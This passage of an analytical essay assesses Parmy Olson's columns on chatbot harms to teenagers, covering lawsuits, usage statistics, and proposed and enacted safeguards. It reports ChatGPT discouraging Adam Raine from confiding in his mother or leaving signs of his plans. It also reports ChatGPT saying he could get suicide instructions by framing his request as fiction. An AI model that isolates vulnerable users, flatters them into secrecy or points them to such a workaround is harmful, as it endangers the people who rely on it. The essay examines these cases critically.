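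No trial tested those claims. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that in January 2026, Character.AI, its two founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's suit and others in Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Companies settle for many reasons, including cost and publicity, so the settlement isn't evidence either way about whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death.

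Olson wrote much more about Adam Raine, the 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT for homework the previous September. By March he was spending around four hours a day on it, according to his parents' complaint.

Olson reads the chats as showing ChatGPT encouraging Adam to keep secrets from his family and to depend on it alone. When he said that only ChatGPT knew about his suicide attempts, it thanked him for his trust. When he considered telling his mother how he felt, ChatGPT told him it was "honestly wise" to avoid opening up to her for now. Olson compares this to an abusive relationship in which one partner cuts the other off from friends and family.

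Tuquero (2025), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, quotes further extracts that support her reading. Adam wrote that ChatGPT was his only friend, except perhaps his brother. It replied that his brother had met only the version of him that Adam let him see, whereas it had seen everything and was "still your friend". Later Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans so that someone would find it and stop him. ChatGPT urged him not to, and added, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." That is hard to read as anything but advice to hide his plans from his family.

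Olson is less convincing on why ChatGPT wrote such things. She calls them "textbook tactics" and attributes them to the programming, pointing to memory, open-ended questions and humanlike replies. But "tactics" suggests a purpose, and a model that has learned to agree with people could discourage a boy from talking to his mother without anyone intending it. Still, OpenAI had some warning. Tuquero quotes its report on GPT-4o, the model Adam used, in which the company noted before his death that users might form social relationships with the AI and need other people less.

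Olson concedes that it is "impossible to know" why Adam took his own life, and she notes that he was more isolated than most teenagers because he was finishing his school year at home. The chats are evidence of what ChatGPT did, but they don't show how much difference it made.

After the column appeared, OpenAI called the death a tragedy and denied responsibility. According to Tuquero, the company said that Adam had shown risk factors for suicide long before he used ChatGPT, that he had broken its terms of use, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times. It also said the complaint quoted selectively, and gave the court full transcripts under seal. J. Eli Wade-Scott, a lawyer for the parents, called it disingenuous to shift the blame.

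The risk factors are relevant to whether ChatGPT caused Adam's death, because he might have died without it. They also help his parents' case in one way, since being told to keep quiet could do the most harm to a boy already at risk. The terms of use may affect who is liable, but they are irrelevant to why he died.

### What 1,275 mentions can show

Olson, citing the complaint, reports that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam, which puts his own mentions at roughly 212. The count shows that suicide came up constantly and that ChatGPT kept writing about it at length, so the subject is unlikely to have gone unnoticed.

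The figure of 1,275 counts ChatGPT's mentions of suicide, whether or not they encouraged it. The phrase "suicide prevention hotline" would count, as would a sentence that used the word while pleading with Adam to stay alive. If each of the 100 or so referrals that OpenAI counts mentioned suicide once, they would account for about 8% of the total, or about 24% at three mentions each. Referrals alone probably can't explain the number, but the other mentions could be anything from sympathy to encouragement.

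The comparison with Adam is also flawed because ChatGPT writes far more than its users do. Adam's message about his brother, as Tuquero quotes it, has 32 words, and the reply had 384, twelve times as many. If that ratio held throughout, a chatbot that mentioned suicide six times as often as Adam would have done so half as often per word. One exchange can't establish the usual ratio, but it shows how easily a raw count can mislead. A single total also can't show whether the mentions became more frequent over time. To interpret the 1,275 mentions, someone would have to read them in the full transcripts and sort them by what ChatGPT was urging Adam to do.

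Even a high share of referrals might not clear OpenAI of blame. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that works on children's online safety, told Tuquero that mentioning a hotline while continuing the conversation does not interrupt the harm.

### Where the lawsuits stood in late 2026

Only one of the seven suits that Olson mentioned in November 2025 involves a minor, although her headline was *ChatGPT Is Just Too Dangerous for Teenagers*. Four of the suits concern people who died: Amaurie Lacey (17), Zane Shamblin (23), Joshua Enneking (26) and Joseph Ceccanti (48). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) gives these ages from the plaintiffs' motion. The other three plaintiffs, Irwin, Hannah Madden and Allan Brooks, sued over harm to themselves.

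All seven are now in the same proceeding as the Raine case. Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated 12 suits against OpenAI in the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), dated 3 February, and paused them until they had a trial judge. Adam's father had opposed the coordination. In August the trial judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

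Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported 33 coordinated suits by 1 December 2026. A central dispute was whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would protect the company from stricter product liability rules. The families argue that ChatGPT is a defective product because OpenAI put emotional intimacy ahead of safety. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, published the same day, described families still waiting to learn whether the law could hold the company responsible.

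One of the newer plaintiffs is the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. He told KQED that the words "eudaimonia", a Greek term for a good life, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. Jain represents this family too. The eight attorneys general, and Florida, which sued in June, are making many of the same claims in state courts. They allege that OpenAI promised safety while selling a product that encouraged delusions and failed to discourage suicide, according to Bernard and Hendrix.

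### How many users are in distress?

Chatbot use is now so common among teenagers that lawsuits and news reports cannot settle whether chatbots cause harm. NYU Stern's *Friend or Tool?* cites a 2025 Common Sense Media survey in which 72% of American teenagers had tried AI companions and 52% used them regularly. According to After Babel, the survey was nationally representative and covered ages 13 to 17. When half of all teenagers use a product, some of those who die by suicide will have used it even if it has no effect on the risk, which is why the content of the chats matters so much in the Raine case.

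OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) contains the largest published set of figures on users in distress. It gives estimates of the share of ChatGPT users who showed certain signs in a given week. Tuquero converted the first two estimates into numbers of people using Sam Altman's figure of 800 million weekly users, and the same calculation works for the third.

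| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

One person can show several signs, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once. The estimates also include false alarms. OpenAI compares its system to a medical test for a rare disease. If a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test is right 99% of the time, testing a million people would correctly flag 99 of the 100 who are ill, but also about 10,000 who are well. OpenAI did not give an error rate for its own system, so the true numbers could be well below those in the table, or higher if the system misses many people.

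Even perfect figures would measure distress among users, not harm caused by ChatGPT. Someone who is planning suicide may turn to a chatbot because nobody is available to talk at three in the morning, and may get good advice from it. To estimate harm, researchers would need to know how many of these people would have been in the same state without ChatGPT, for example by comparing them with similar people who don't use chatbots.

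A more useful figure would be how often ChatGPT responds badly to people in distress. OpenAI said its latest update had cut responses that fell short of its standards by 65%, both in conversations about severe mental illness and in those about self-harm. It did not publish the rates before and after for ordinary use, so the cut could have been from 20 bad replies in 100 to seven, or from 20 in 10,000 to seven. The company did publish rates for test conversations it had chosen for their difficulty. In those about mental illness, the earlier version of GPT-5 met its standards 27% of the time and the new version 92%.

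## What remedies does she propose, and what has become of them?

Olson wants companies to slow chatbots down and make them less humanlike, parents to have controls they can use, legislators to fill gaps in the law, and users to manage their own settings. Companies and governments have since acted on much of this, though usually in a weaker form than she proposed. When testers tried OpenAI's alerts to parents, one of the main new safeguards, the alerts did not arrive.

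| Who must act | Remedy | Whose idea |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Compulsory breaks after 30 minutes, or a daily cap of one hour | Olson, February 2025 |
| Companies | Reminders that the bot is artificial | Olson, February 2025 |
| Companies | Friction, such as pauses, warnings and requests for consent | Tomasz Hollanek, with Olson's approval |
| Companies | Software that doesn't pretend to care, and safeguards that are hard to evade | Olson, August 2025 |
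| Companies | Age prediction, with an identity check in doubtful cases | OpenAI, with Olson's approval |
| Companies and parents | Parental controls that are easy to find and use | OpenAI's plan; ease of use is Olson's condition |
| Legislators | Oversight of AI developers | Olson, July 2025 |
| Legislators | Protections borrowed from family law | Meetali Jain, with Olson's approval |
| Users | Custom instructions, and taking questions to people | Amelia Miller, with Olson's approval |

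### Time limits

A one-hour daily cap would sharply cut the time that the people Olson interviewed spend with chatbots. Elias, who spent two to five hours a day on Character.AI, would lose one to four of those hours, or 50% to 80%. The American teenager who reported five to seven hours would lose 80% to 86%, and Melissa would lose two of her three hours with Lachlan.

How much a time limit would cost the company depends on how it makes money. If users pay a flat subscription, shorter hours cost it nothing directly and save on computing, though some users might cancel or stop paying for extras such as longer memory. Advertising revenue depends much more on time. Suppose that out of every 100 users, ten chat for five hours a day and the other 90 for 20 minutes. A one-hour cap would affect only those ten, but it would cut total daily use from 80 hours to 40, halving the time available for showing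 advertisements. Olson acknowledges that limits carry financial risks, but her example is Replika, which lost users in 2023 after removing a feature, not after limiting their time.

She cites no evidence that caps help people. The four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI can't show whether they do, because participants chose how long to talk. A user who reaches the limit on one app can also open another, and a break after 30 minutes won't reduce total use if the user comes straight back. Her August column in the Taipei Times contains a better argument for breaks, which is OpenAI's admission that its safety systems "can degrade" during long interactions. But a break helps with that only if the user returns to a new conversation.

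Companies and legislators have mostly chosen break reminders over compulsory stops. Slashdot's *OpenAI Faces Safety Scrutiny After Introducing 'ChatGPT For Teens'* reports that ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026 for ages 13 to 17, suggests a break after 90 minutes of use within three hours. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbot operators to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. Elias would never see California's reminder on a two-hour day and would see it once in five hours of continuous chat.

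Parents who link their account to their child's can set quiet hours when ChatGPT won't work, Eastern Eye reports. These limit when a teenager can chat, but not necessarily for how long.

### Software that admits what it is

Olson's request for reminders is based on the assumption that people become attached partly because they forget they are talking to software. Jain doubted this in the July column, also in the Taipei Times, telling Olson that most users probably don't think the chatbot is real, but "what they do think is real is the relationship". The sycophancy experiments by Cheng and colleagues are consistent with her view, since telling participants that a reply came from an AI made no significant difference to how it affected them. *Why Simple Bot Transparency Won’t Protect Users From AI Companions* (Frei and Sparzynski, 2025) also objects to relying on disclosure.

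Legislators have nevertheless widely adopted reminders, perhaps because they are cheap and easy to check. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. SB 243 requires similar reminders for minors. Both laws also require companies to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, which is probably the more useful provision.

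In August 2025 Olson made a more demanding request, that companies stop designing software that "pretends to understand or care". OpenAI has moved some way towards this for teenagers. Eastern Eye reports that OpenAI says the teen version is designed not to encourage the idea that the chatbot has feelings or consciousness. But a chatbot can say it has no feelings and still flatter users, and the evidence against flattery is much stronger than the evidence against humanlike cues.

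Hollanek's friction would take effect at the moment of risk. Olson proposed something similar in July 2025, writing that ChatGPT should warn users who might be close to a psychotic break. Sam Altman had said that OpenAI hadn't worked out how to do this, and that users complained when ChatGPT cautioned them. Those complaints show why friction is commercially difficult, since a warning that interrupts an enjoyable conversation will annoy many of the people it is meant to protect.

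### Age checks

A company can't apply separate safeguards to teenagers unless it knows which users are teenagers. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that it would estimate users' ages from how they talk to ChatGPT, treat them as under 18 when it was unsure, and ask for identification from anyone who wanted to prove otherwise. Olson compared this to a liquor store checking ID. ChatGPT would refuse flirtation and sexual content with users it took to be minors, and would not discuss suicide with them even for a story. The last rule addressed a gap in the safeguards. According to the complaint in the Raine case, ChatGPT told Adam he could get detailed instructions if he was writing fiction.

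Jain wanted the ban on suicide instructions to cover adults too, and asked Olson why there couldn't be "bright lines around those outputs". Olson reports this without saying whether she agrees, and calls OpenAI's narrower plan a step forward. Jain has the stronger position, because OpenAI could apply a rule to everyone without identifying anyone's age, so a teenager couldn't evade it by posing as an adult.

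The main objection to age checks is that they reduce adults' privacy. OpenAI accepts this, calling the checks "a privacy compromise for adults" but a worthwhile one, as Slashdot reported. The number of adults affected depends on how often the software is wrong. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18 and that the software judges 90% of each group correctly. It would catch 90 minors and miss ten, but also mistake 90 adults for minors, so half the people facing an identity check would be adults. Treating doubtful cases as minors would catch more minors but also subject more adults to checks.

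OpenAI's *Japan Teen Safety Blueprint* promises an appeal for users who think the company has misjudged their age. That helps with mistakes, but not with privacy if the appeal requires a document. Olson thinks age checks are worth it if they keep a vulnerable child "from falling down a rabbit hole". Her argument would be stronger if she said how many children they would protect. OpenAI's system still lets some through, and Slashdot notes that teenagers who have lied about their age may keep using the adult version.

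### Parental controls

OpenAI introduced parental controls on 29 September 2025, NYU Stern reports, less than two weeks after Olson's column about them. Parents link their account to their child's through an emailed invitation. They can then turn off memory and receive an alert if ChatGPT detects that the child is in distress. Olson's main condition was that parents without technical knowledge should be able to find and use the controls.

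Olson had good reason to worry, because existing parental controls can be hard to set up. She points out that parents must go through six levels of menus to block adult websites on an iPhone. Google's Family Link can require them to sign out of an account on the child's phone, create a new one and connect the two devices, and she knows parents who gave up. She cites a 2025 study by the Family Online Safety Institute, a nonprofit, which found that only about 47% of parents used parental controls on smartphones. Many didn't know how to set them up or found the process too hard. If parents used ChatGPT's controls at the same rate, more than half of families would not get alerts, however well the alerts worked.

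The usual reply is to protect teenagers by default, and OpenAI now does some of this. The teen version restricts content automatically, but a parent has to set up the alerts. Parents cannot read the conversations, which protects teenagers' privacy but requires parents to trust OpenAI to notice when something is wrong.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) gives parents little reason for that trust. The institute, part of Common Sense Media, tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch of the teen version and rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. ChatGPT kept refusing explicit sexual roleplay, but other protections failed, and some got worse with the new version. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, but no alert arrived.

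*ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes some of these conversations. A tester posing as a 13-year-old spent 15 minutes talking about harming herself. In a 30-minute conversation on another account, a tester wrote about making a plan to end her life. Even an hour of talk about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder produced no alert.

Bad luck is an unlikely explanation. If each of the 13 accounts had an independent 30% chance of producing an alert, the chance of getting no alerts would be about 1%. But the accounts were all new, so a single fault affecting new accounts could explain every failure, and the alerts may work better on accounts with a longer history. Common Sense is also not neutral, since it sponsored a California bill to restrict companion chatbots for children. Still, its complaint is specific enough for OpenAI to check.

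OpenAI told reporters that a trained person reviews every alert before the company sends it, according to Slashdot. That answers Olson's September 2025 question about human moderators, but it doesn't explain why the testers' accounts produced no alerts.

### Keeping teenagers off chatbots

The headline of Olson's November 2025 column in the Financial Express, *ChatGPT is just too dangerous for teens*, implies that teenagers shouldn't use the product. It doesn't specify whether the law, the company or parents should keep them off it. Newspaper editors often write headlines, so the wording may not be Olson's. The column opens with Jacob Irwin, who lost his job and went into psychiatric care. Olson then writes that ChatGPT's "validation loops" seem to have led some users to psychosis, self-harm and suicide.

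According to a report on The Good Men Project, Character.AI had already announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by 25 November. Until then, it would limit them to two hours of chat a day and gradually reduce that limit. This temporary cap was much like the one Olson had suggested, but started at twice the length.

The company said it was acting on reports and feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents. In the same announcement, it promised to set up an AI Safety Lab, an independent nonprofit to work on safety alignment.

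Legislators have found it harder to exclude teenagers. California's AB 1064, the bill Common Sense sponsored, would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, among other dangers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, on the day he signed SB 243, because he feared it might amount to a total ban on minors using chatbots. Later that month, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act in the US Congress. As introduced, the bill would bar companies from providing AI companions to minors and require them to verify every chatbot user's age.

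Such bans face a constitutional objection in the United States. Techdirt's *Don't Ban Kids From Using Chatbots* argues that what a chatbot writes is speech, that the First Amendment protects the vast majority of it, and that a ban would cut young people off from lawful ideas and information. The courts have not settled this. In May 2025 the federal judge in the Setzer case declined, at an early stage, to hold that Character.AI's output was speech.

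*From bans to recalls* (Brookings, 2026) instead compares AI companions to medical products. It argues that if companions are a public health problem, the government can bar minors from them as it keeps harmful medical products off the market. It also notes that drugs and medical devices need proof of safety before they go on sale, while information technology does not. The comparison is more convincing for apps designed solely for companionship than for ChatGPT, which a teenager might use for both homework and comfort.

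A ban could also stop a teenager with nobody to talk to from getting sensible advice from a chatbot, including advice to find a person. Supporters of a ban can reply that the Raine transcripts show the opposite, but neither side has figures for how often each occurs. Keeping teenagers off ChatGPT also would not have helped the adults in six of the seven lawsuits that Olson cites in her November column.

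### Law

Olson wrote in February 2025 that companion companies were operating in "a regulatory vacuum". She said the European Union's AI Act largely overlooked them and China had no binding rules. Her description of China is now out of date. In December 2025, the Chinese internet regulator published draft rules that would make providers remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. Asia Times links the rules to reported cases of harm, including that of a 75-year-old man who asked his wife for a divorce because he had become attached to an avatar.

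Five Chinese agencies issued the final measures on 10 April 2026, effective 15 July. The blog post *China Regulated AI Companions. The West Is Still Debating Whether To Care* (hrbrmstr, 2026) calls them the first national framework dedicated to AI that simulates a personality and sustains emotional interaction. ByteDance, which makes the chatbot Doubao, responded by disabling the feature that let users create their own agents. No reminder has produced as strong a reaction, although disabling the feature also took it away from people who used it harmlessly.

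The EU still has no law specifically on companions. The AI Act bans manipulation that causes significant harm, as Olson acknowledged in spring 2025, and requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious. Consumer law and the Digital Services Act also apply to some products. She complained that these rules miss the slow influence of a chatbot designed to be a friend, which is still a fair criticism. Such influence is difficult for a regulator to prove because it happens in private conversations and affects people unevenly. In *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots*, OpenAI asks for more targeted youth rules in the EU and the UK, but "without limiting access to beneficial tools".

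American states have begun to regulate the methods companies use to bring people back. Colorado's HB 1263 prohibits giving points or rewards at unpredictable intervals, the technique that makes slot machines hard to leave. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, accepts that some rewards are harmful, for example a companion that becomes "sad" when a user fails to log in. But ITIF would rather give parents the controls, because a feature that is addictive for one child may be valuable for another. Children do differ, but the 47% figure is a problem for this approach, because a child's protection would depend on whether a parent finds the right menu.

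Most of the legislation still doesn't address Olson's largest worry. Brookings divides the harm from companions into missing guardrails, addictive design and disrupted social skills, and finds that most legislative solutions address missing guardrails. The most comprehensive solutions, which also cover social skills, look like bans to most people. Guardrails are easier to legislate because a regulator can test whether a chatbot gives out suicide instructions, but can't easily test whether it is making a 14-year-old less patient with her friends.

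Jain proposes borrowing from family law to address that kind of harm. Family law lets courts step into relationships where one side may have far more power than the other. Jain wants protections that build on ChatGPT's practice of sending people in distress to a loved one, and Olson agrees that if the bonds feel real, "the responsibility to safeguard those bonds should be real too". Neither spells out what a company would have to do. OpenAI's parental alerts are perhaps the nearest thing in use, since they are supposed to bring in a relative at the moment of danger, but they cover only teenagers with linked accounts.

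Some politicians oppose any new rules. In *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule* (Olson, 2025), the former British prime minister Rishi Sunak tells Olson that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate". He thought companies were working well with the security researchers in London who tested their models. The companies had volunteered for those tests and could stop taking part.

### What users can do

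Amelia Miller's advice needs no legislation. As Olson describes it in The Star, a user first decides what the chatbot is for, which Miller calls writing a "Personal AI Constitution", and then tells it in the settings to be succinct and professional. ChatGPT adds these custom instructions to a system prompt that the company writes, so the user can change the chatbot's tone without removing the company's rules. Olson's description of this as altering the system prompt is therefore not quite right.

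The other half of the advice is to ask people for help more often, starting with small questions. Dunn's experiment on rehearsing difficult conversations suggests that the two halves can work together. Miller's work has since reached a wider audience through KQED's *Are Chatbots Harming Our Relationships?* (2026), but Olson cites no test of whether Miller's clients end up less dependent. The method suits people who already want to cut back, because someone who enjoys ChatGPT's praise can delete the instruction or replace it with one asking for more.
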